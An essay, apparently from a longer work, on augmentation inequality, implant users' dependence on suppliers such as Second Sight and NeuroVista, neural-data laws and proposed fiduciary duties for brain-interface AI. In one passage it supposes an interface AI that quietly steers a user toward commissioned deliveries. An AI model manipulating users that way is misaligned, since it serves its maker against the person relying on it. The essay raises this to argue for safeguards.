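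A temporary lead can also have permanent effects. In the 1880s and 1890s, European armies had machine guns and modern rifles that most African armies lacked, and they conquered nearly the whole continent. Ethiopia had bought modern rifles in time and defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Elsewhere the weapons arrived too late to undo the conquest. Six years of better judgement might likewise be enough for augmented people to buy a great deal of land or write the laws on who may get an implant.

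### What would happen to everyone else's income

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, think merger could massively increase inequality unless governments widen access to it. They point out that human intelligence currently varies little compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species. If people could buy intelligence, the richest might become orders of magnitude more productive than the rest. Rich people would also keep buying it for fear of being overtaken by each other. Everyone else would have to rely on freely available technology, which would lag further behind if innovation were faster.

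They compare augmentation to health care, which some countries treat as a right and others sell to those who can pay. In the United States, the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor has widened in recent decades, partly because of unequal access to expensive new treatments. The comparison supports their view that the outcome depends on policy, since countries with similar medicine have made very different choices.

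Korinek and Stiglitz argue this part in prose, but the same paper has a simple model of machines that replace workers, and it can be adapted to augmented people. In the model, output depends on capital and on the total amount of labour, whoever or whatever supplies it:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and equipment, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour that can do the same jobs. Adding machine labour makes labour more plentiful, so wages fall, and the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose.

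Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten of them get implants that make each one as productive as eleven ordinary workers. The economy now has the equivalent of 200 ordinary workers. Under a standard Cobb-Douglas production function in which two thirds of income goes to labour, an ordinary worker's pay falls by about 21 percent. The augmented workers earn about 8.7 times as much as before, because they do eleven times the work at the lower rate.

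High profits then attract investment. Once the amount of capital has doubled too, ordinary workers earn their old wage again and augmented workers earn eleven times their old wage. But if production also needs something that investors can't make more of, such as land, ordinary workers' wages stay below their old level and landowners get richer.

Either way, the ten augmented workers' share of all wages rises from 10 percent to 55 percent. If money buys political influence, power would shift towards them even in the version where nobody loses income. The example generously assumes that augmented people compete with everyone else, though some might instead invent things that make others more productive, as Buchanan hopes. It is also generous in assuming an elevenfold gain, which nothing about current implants suggests, though it is less far-fetched for someone who can afford a large team of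 AI agents.

Korinek and Stiglitz think the richest augmented people could eventually become so different that they would effectively be another species. Unaugmented people would then have to bid against them for land and energy, and might decide they couldn't afford children. Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving ordinary humans permanent rights to some of these resources and forbidding them to sell those rights, an arrangement they compare to a reservation. The history of Native American reservations shows why the ban on selling would matter, and that whoever holds power can change a reservation's rules. From 1887, US law divided much tribal land into private plots that owners could eventually sell, and by 1934 Native Americans had lost about two thirds of their land.

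### Who wants an implant

Most Americans say they wouldn't want a brain chip to improve their thinking, though their answers concern a device that doesn't exist. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults about chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 20 percent said they would want one, and 78 percent said they wouldn't. Fifty-seven percent thought widespread use would increase the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans, and about one in ten thought it would reduce it. About a third had wanted a similar chip in a smaller Pew survey in 2016, but the question was different, so people may not have become more reluctant.

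The 2021 survey predates ChatGPT and the first Neuralink operation, either of which could have changed people's minds. People may also change their minds when others start buying implants. Many who once saw no need for a mobile phone now have one because their bank or employer expects it. But distrust could lead large groups to refuse even a cheap and useful implant, as Bognar predicts.

Even 20 percent of American adults, about 50 million people, would be far too many for surgeons to handle. The world's hospitals took about four decades to give cochlear implants to about one million people. For a long time, a shortage of operations would probably limit augmentation more than a shortage of volunteers, and in a market the operations would go to those who could pay most.

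### Banning augmentation or spreading it

If augmentation would widen inequality, a government might simply ban it. The philosopher Walter Veit examined this idea in 2018, focusing on cognitive enhancement. He breaks the case for a ban into three steps:

1. Enhancement would make existing inequalities worse.
2. Inequality harms society.
3. Governments should prohibit new technologies that harm society.

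Veit rejects the first step for lack of evidence. Many enhancers, from coffee to meditation, are cheap or free, and he accepts the thin evidence that modafinil helps weaker performers most. If an expensive chip raised people's wages, he expects banks would lend them the money for it, as they do for education, or employers would pay. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they wouldn't help everyone. An employer gains most from augmenting its most valuable staff, who are already well paid. And if every applicant borrowed for the same chip, the wage advantage would shrink and they would still have to repay the loans.

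Veit disputes the second step, arguing much as Buchanan does that enhanced people's discoveries would also help the unenhanced, and that this could outweigh the harm. Both arguments are about well-being and don't address power.

Veit's argument against the third step is the most useful here, because it applies even if enhancement does increase inequality. Under a ban, some people would buy the technology illegally, at higher prices and greater risk, and others would go abroad for it. The government would also have to decide what to do with offenders, and it could hardly order brain surgery to remove an illegal enhancement. Veit concludes that a ban could leave access more unequal than a free market would, and he prefers options between the two, such as subsidies for poor families.

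The comparison with alcohol during Prohibition works better for pills than for implants. People could make gin at home, but a brain implant needs an operating theatre and a company to maintain it, so a ban would stop most people. It would be least effective against the very rich, who could fly to a clinic abroad, as some deaf people already fly to India. If 20 percent of adults would have bought a legal implant but only 0.1 percent get an illegal one, the ban spares most people from having to keep up with their neighbours but makes the augmented elite smaller and richer. Whether that elite would be more dangerous depends on how much the implant does, since a few thousand people who could only type slightly faster wouldn't be a threat.

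In 2011, Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane proposed a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation to speed up the spread of useful inventions. It would offer prizes and grants for inventions that help the worst off, and longer patents to companies that made their products widely affordable. If a valuable invention was spreading too slowly, the institute could license other manufacturers to make it, with compensation for the owner.

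This would directly shorten the lag. If poorer users had to wait twenty years for a patent to expire while the best device doubled in power every three years, they would have about 1 percent of the leaders' computing power. If the institute licensed copies after six years, they would have 25 percent. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest shorter patents for a related reason, to shift more of an innovation's benefits from the innovator to the public. The usual objection is that this slows innovation, which is a real drawback, although slower progress would narrow the gap further.

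AIDS drugs are the best precedent. Kurzweil cites them as another technology whose price collapsed, from over $10,000 per patient per year to about $100 in poor countries. But the price fell largely because Indian companies made cheap copies, campaigners fought the patents, and foreign governments paid for much of the treatment. Millions of people died before the drugs reached them. A chemist can copy a pill and a nurse can hand it out, but a licensed copy of an implant would still need surgeons, technicians and access to the AI. Buchanan's institute would therefore also have to pay for training and upkeep, or concentrate on devices that don't require surgery.

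It would also need the cooperation of the countries where the leading companies are based. They might agree to share a device that treats paralysis, but they would be much less likely to share one that gave them a military or economic advantage, and might try to lengthen the lag. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep China behind.

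## Who controls an implant once it is in use

Even if Buchanan's institute made implants as cheap and common as phones, users would still depend on the companies that update the software, supply the spare parts and run the AI. Critics of capitalism think this dependence matters at least as much as who can afford a device. They argue that if augmentation is developed under present patterns of ownership, it would give power mainly to the people who own the systems, and users could become much more capable while having less say over their own lives.

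In the book *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) judges transhumanism by three values that Max More and Natasha Vita-More, two of its leading figures, claim for it: inclusivity, plurality and the continuous questioning of knowledge. He concludes that none is likely to be realised while profit and rivalry between states direct the technology.

### The critique from capitalism

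Thomas's argument about knowledge draws on Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism". Internet companies discovered that they could use the traces people leave on websites to predict what they will do next. The companies sold these predictions to advertisers, who wanted better ones, so the companies collected more data. Eventually they found that they could predict behaviour more reliably by shaping it. Trade secrecy law kept their methods hidden, so they knew far more about people than people knew about them. Thomas calls the end point of this process "Data Totalitarianism". He has markets in mind, unlike Rafferty, who feared the police. An interface that recorded its user's brain all day would be a rich new source of data.

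Thomas calls the pressure to keep up with augmented rivals "Transcendent Conformity". People who gave in would get whatever abilities the market rewards, which might not be the ones they wanted. He borrows an example from the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who suggests that the most enhanced people today are probably American soldiers. Few of us would want to take their place in combat. Night-vision goggles let a soldier do things a civilian can't, but her commanders decide where she uses them.

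Thomas gives a rather unusual answer to the question of who rules. He thinks competition determines much of how this system is run, and he doesn't think a secret group runs it. The owners benefit from the system, but they also have to keep up with competitors. Still, an executive who is afraid of losing to a rival can decide what happens to a million users, who have no such power over him.

More, by contrast, thinks free markets reward initiative, encourage diversity and decentralise power. Sandberg argues that letting people change themselves is one of the best ways to stop others from using them as mere tools, and that the right to refuse protects them against enforced conformity. Thomas replies that the right to refuse does little against influences that shape what people want.

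Thomas is persuasive about pressure at work, as the bookkeeper's case suggests. But if circumstances shape everything people want, they also shape the wish to refuse, and we need some way to tell harmful influences from ordinary ones. He also exaggerates how much control data provides. Most people who see an online advertisement don't click on it, and Thomas himself concludes that the attempt at total control is futile, because new technology keeps producing effects nobody predicted.

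More's argument works only if dissatisfied customers can leave. Phone users can switch suppliers fairly easily, but someone with an implant may need surgery to do so, and there may be no other supplier.

### What happened to Argus II users

The Argus II was a retinal implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a belt-worn computer, which reduced each image to 60 pixels. The glasses then transmitted this pattern to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the implant, and Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris investigated what happened to them in an article for IEEE Spectrum, which StatNano (2022) reposted. The maker, Second Sight, charged about $150,000 for the device in the United States. One patient estimated the full cost, including surgery and training, at $497,000, though insurers usually paid most of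 it.

In July 2019 Second Sight told users that it was phasing out the implant to concentrate on Orion, a brain implant for blindness, but promised that support would continue. In March 2020 it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff, and within weeks it was auctioning its equipment. It didn't tell the users. According to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark As Its Startup Struggles* (2022), some found out only when they had a medical problem and nobody answered the phone.

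Ross Doerr was expecting a software upgrade for his Second Sight implant when his therapist told him that she and her colleagues had lost their jobs. He then developed severe vertigo, and his doctor ordered an MRI to rule out a brain tumour. Clinics were supposed to check with Second Sight before scanning anyone with the implant, but they couldn't reach the company. Doerr had a CT scan instead, which found nothing but left him unsure whether he had a tumour, and his dentist was afraid to X-ray him.

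Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, dropped his belt computer in November 2020 and it shattered. The implant in his eye was undamaged but useless without the computer. He asked other users for help and had a working system again by February 2021, using parts from a patient who had given up on the device and a doctor who had a spare.

We don't know how many people lost working vision because Second Sight withdrew, but it was probably far fewer than 350. Some had already stopped using the implant because it didn't help them. Barbara Campbell's device stopped working in a New York subway station in 2013, while the company was still in business, and it tried to repair the device. All the remaining users lost the promised upgrades and had no one to call when something went wrong.

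Argus II users had little remedy, and Harris told Science Friday that it was legally unclear who was responsible for supporting them. After the journalists got in touch, Second Sight wrote to tell users that it had a limited stock of glasses and belt computers. The company merged with a drug-implant firm in August 2022, and according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, its vision technology went to a subsidiary called Cortigent. StatNano (2023) expected this to give Argus II users a "steady (if dwindling)" supply, though nobody can repair the part inside the eye.

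Thomas uses a distinction from Sarewitz and the engineer Braden Allenby that applies here. At one level, we judge a technology by whether it does its job, and the Argus II often did. At the next level, the technology is part of a system of companies, laws and habits that nobody fully controls. Doerr's implant could work perfectly and still keep him from getting a scan, because a hospital's safety procedure relied on a phone number.

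The case also supports Thomas's complaint about who has the knowledge. Aries Arditi, a vision scientist who led part of the clinical trial, says he found weaknesses in the quality of users' vision and that Second Sight wouldn't let him publish the results. The company says it disagreed with his analysis and discouraged publication. Either way, people deciding whether to have the operation didn't see his results.

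But Second Sight lost money even at $150,000 a device, and patients suffered because the company was weak. The case shows that implants can make people dependent, as Thomas predicts, but not that anyone gets rich from their dependence.

Sandberg wrote about these users in *Your eyes will be discontinued*. He says that blaming "late stage capitalism" leads nowhere, because public programmes also end and health systems don't usually make implants. The Orion trial, in which six people received a brain implant, supports him. The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial for five years, but an implant can stay in someone's head for decades. Sandberg also rejects avoiding technologies that need complicated upkeep, since patients usually have no easier treatment. Perk says he has never regretted his implant. Sandberg's point doesn't excuse governments from helping, though, because keeping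 a phone line open would have cost a public body far less than developing a new eye.

### Rita Leggett's lost device

Rita Leggett, an Australian, lost a brain implant that was working well. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, doctors diagnosed her with severe epilepsy when she was three, and as an adult she couldn't go to the supermarket alone. She was one of 15 people in a trial of an implant from the company NeuroVista. Electrodes recorded her brain activity, and a handheld unit warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medicine or get somewhere safe. She lived with it happily for about three years. In 2013, after spending about $70 million, NeuroVista ran out of money, and her neurologist told her the device would have to come out.

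Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) argue in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* that removing Leggett's implant "robbed" her of abilities she had never had before she received it. Cook had led the trial. They ask whether removing such a device raises a human rights issue, since Leggett felt that it had become part of her. By Clark's test for what belongs to a mind, she might have been right, because the device was always available and she trusted its warnings.

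Leggett consented to the operation to remove her implant, although some news reports say she was forced to give it up. The people running the trial let her keep the device for as long as they could, and that extra time was her only remedy. If the battery had run out or the wound had become infected, the company wouldn't have been there to help. Agreements for such trials don't usually provide for maintenance afterwards, according to a post on a BMJ blog, so participants may have no practical alternative to removal.

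Investors stopped funding NeuroVista, which she depended on, for reasons that had nothing to do with her. Nobody involved wanted power over her, but she had no way to make the investors continue, and morphological freedom could not keep the company in business.

### When one group supplies the interface and the AI

Second Sight and NeuroVista were small companies that failed. A large and successful supplier would be much less likely to abandon its users, but it would have more opportunity to use their dependence. On January 15, 2026, OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the funding round at about $250 million, with Bain Capital and the entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the other reported investors.

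OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The Financial Times had reported the previous August that he wouldn't be investing in the company. Not investing reduces his conflict of interest, but founders often receive shares without investing, and the announcement doesn't mention whether he received any. Merge Labs has no product yet. It hopes to read the brain with ultrasound and specially designed molecules, without putting implants into brain tissue.

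OpenAI will help to build the company's AI models, and says that interfaces will benefit from an AI operating system that can "interpret intent" and cope with limited and noisy signals. When a signal is noisy, the software has to guess, and whoever trains the software influences its guesses. Suppose a user is hungry and thinks vaguely about dinner. Her brain signals could mean that she wants to book a table, order a delivery or look up a recipe. The model orders a delivery, and she believes it knew what she wanted. If the model's maker earns a commission on deliveries, she cannot tell whether the commission affected the choice.

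A chatbot can favour its owner's partners too, but its user typed the request and can compare the answer with it. With an interface that interprets intent, the supplier's software also writes the request. A company that owned both the interface and the AI could make it hard to connect a competitor's AI, and a user who switched might have to train a new device from scratch. Musk is in the same position as Altman, having founded both Neuralink and the AI company xAI.

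Separate ownership of the device and the AI would help with some of this. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company that is trying to turn thoughts into text with a headband. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026), she imagines a morning in 2027 when Conduit's software turns her passing thoughts into written instructions every ten seconds and sends them to an AI agent. A user could presumably switch to a different AI and keep the headband.

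She predicts that by 2030, AI companies will train their models to take Conduit's encoded signals directly. Everyone would then have to deal with Conduit. The written instructions might also disappear, leaving users unable to read how the system interpreted what they meant. Casey Harrell, who uses the UC Davis speech implant, can correct his statements because they appear as words.

Regulators could require interfaces to work with competing AI systems, much as the EU already makes Apple open some iPhone features to other companies' devices. They could also require interfaces to show users a readable version of each instruction. These requirements would make it easier to leave a bad supplier, which would bring the market closer to the one More describes.

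### Laws on neural data

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on the recordings. Between April 2024 and June 2025, at least four US states passed laws protecting neural data: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's lets people limit what companies do with the data. Connecticut's, which applies from July 2026, requires companies to get consent first but covers only data from the central nervous system. Data from Meta's wristband, which reads muscle signals in the forearm to control a computer, would probably fall outside Connecticut's definition.

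Chile went further by amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, who had campaigned for the change as a senator, then relied on it to sue Emotiv, an American company whose headset he had used, for keeping recordings of his brain activity on its servers. Emotiv said he had accepted its terms and it had anonymised the data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his recordings and told Chilean authorities to examine the device. The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company. But Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties to the case, so Emotiv's other customers would have to bring their own cases.

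In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use by children and warns against monitoring employees' productivity. It isn't binding, so each government decides how much of it to apply. Even so, campaigners in nearly every country can cite it as a standard that their own government has accepted.

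These data laws would not have helped the people whose devices failed. Leggett wanted to keep her implant, and a right to delete its recordings would not have let her do that. Data laws also do little to stop software from steering a user, as in the pizza example. The software could still steer her even if she agreed to every recording and the company kept them perfectly secure.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as one possible means. Nudging someone to buy a pizza they don't need wouldn't count as significant harm. A thousand small nudges might, but somebody would have to prove that they happened.

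### A duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want the law to treat AI that handles brain data somewhat like a doctor or a lawyer. These professionals owe their clients fiduciary duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality because they hold power over people who can't easily check how it is used. An AI that can read and influence a person's intentions would have to use that ability entirely for her benefit.

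They think the need is greater here than in medicine because users can't observe how software interprets their signals. A robotic arm might respond to brain activity that comes before a conscious decision, which would make it smooth to use, but software with the same access could nudge the decision. Some consumer sleep headbands already record brain waves and play sounds meant to alter them, so devices that both read and influence the brain no longer require surgery.

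A duty of loyalty would cover the commission on deliveries, which data laws miss, but a breach would be hard to detect. Suppose the software chooses delivery on 40 percent of such evenings without a commission and 46 percent with one. A user who has 30 of these evenings a year would get about 14 deliveries instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. An auditor who compared 10,000 evenings of each kind would expect about 600 extra deliveries, far too many for chance to explain. The duty is therefore enforceable only if auditors can see data from many users, and the supplier controls that data. An audit could also expose users' brain data to another party, although the auditor might need only the software's choices and not the recordings.

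Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose building the duties into the software through a "guardian model" and suitable training, backed by legislation, oversight bodies and changes to how companies are run. The outside backing seems essential, because a guardian trained by the supplier will probably reflect the supplier's idea of what benefits the user. Company directors also have duties to their company and its shareholders, so a law would have to establish whose interests come first when a software change would be profitable but slightly bad for users. Their paper proposes such a law rather than describing an existing one.

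### Security and the right to repair

Security rules mostly protect users from strangers. The United States puts brain implants in its strictest class of medical device, but its cybersecurity guidance for them was voluntary until the end of 2022. Manufacturers must now submit security information when they apply to sell a new device. The change came late for older implants, since implants last 10 to 30 years and many older ones can't accept software updates. If healthy people start buying brain interfaces, those with no medical purpose may come under general consumer product rules in Europe.

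*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites a 2020 survey in which none of seven earlier devices encrypted its data. Several were research prototypes, and Neuralink, also on the list, hadn't yet put an implant in a person, so the survey is weak evidence about today's products. The paper recommends encryption, updates that don't need surgery, fewer network connections and strict checks on who may change the software.

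Those checks would keep out a criminal but not the manufacturer, which normally has permission. They could also keep out the user. According to the paper, secure devices would prevent "biohacking", in which people modify their own implants, perhaps to gain abilities the manufacturer never offered. There are good safety reasons to prevent this, since a mistake could injure somebody's brain, but it means the manufacturer decides which abilities a person may get from a device in her own head.

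Sandberg, by contrast, argues that the right to repair applies especially strongly to implants, and that manufacturers should publish technical information and use open interfaces so that others can take over if the company fails. He also wants patients to learn who will maintain the device and what happens if that company closes, and then to consent to the economic arrangements as well as the surgery. Perk's story shows why openness matters, because he recovered his vision with second-hand parts that a system with strict digital locks might have rejected.

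Both concerns are reasonable, and a compromise is possible. The manufacturer could keep its locks while it supports the device, but deposit the keys and technical documents with a regulator, who would release them to approved repairers if support ended. Users could also have the right to refuse an update or return to the previous version. These measures would give users some control over changes without letting just anyone make them. They would also make it harder for a government to impose its own update, at least where the government obeys the law.

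### Paying for lifelong support

Even with every document available, someone has to pay the engineers. Sandberg cites the bioethicist Joseph Fins, who thinks researchers and sponsors have a duty not to abandon people they have implanted. Similarly, under the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code of ethics for medical research, sponsors must arrange care for participants who will still need it after a trial, and must do so before the trial begins. Sandberg objects that a bankrupt company can't fulfil a duty, however clear it is.

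Other industries usually solve this by collecting the money early. Before they start mining, American coal companies must post a bond for restoring the land, so that the money is there if they go bankrupt. A maker of implants could likewise put money into a protected fund for each implant operation.

This would be expensive for small companies. If a basic team of engineers, therapists and a spare parts supplier cost $3 million a year, a company with 350 users would spend about $8,600 per user each year, or roughly $171,000 over 20 years, which is more than the price of an Argus II. A company with 100,000 users would spend $300 per user each year, even if its team cost ten times as much.

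The largest supplier can guarantee lifelong support at the lowest cost. Strickland told Science Friday that most brain implants already on the market come from big companies like Medtronic, which are unlikely to disappear soon. Careful patients would probably choose one of them. But if everyone chose the company least likely to abandon them, that company would face little competition and could set its own terms. Governments could partly prevent this by making all manufacturers pay into a common fund, which would let a small company offer the same guarantee as a large one. However, careful companies would end up paying for reckless ones.
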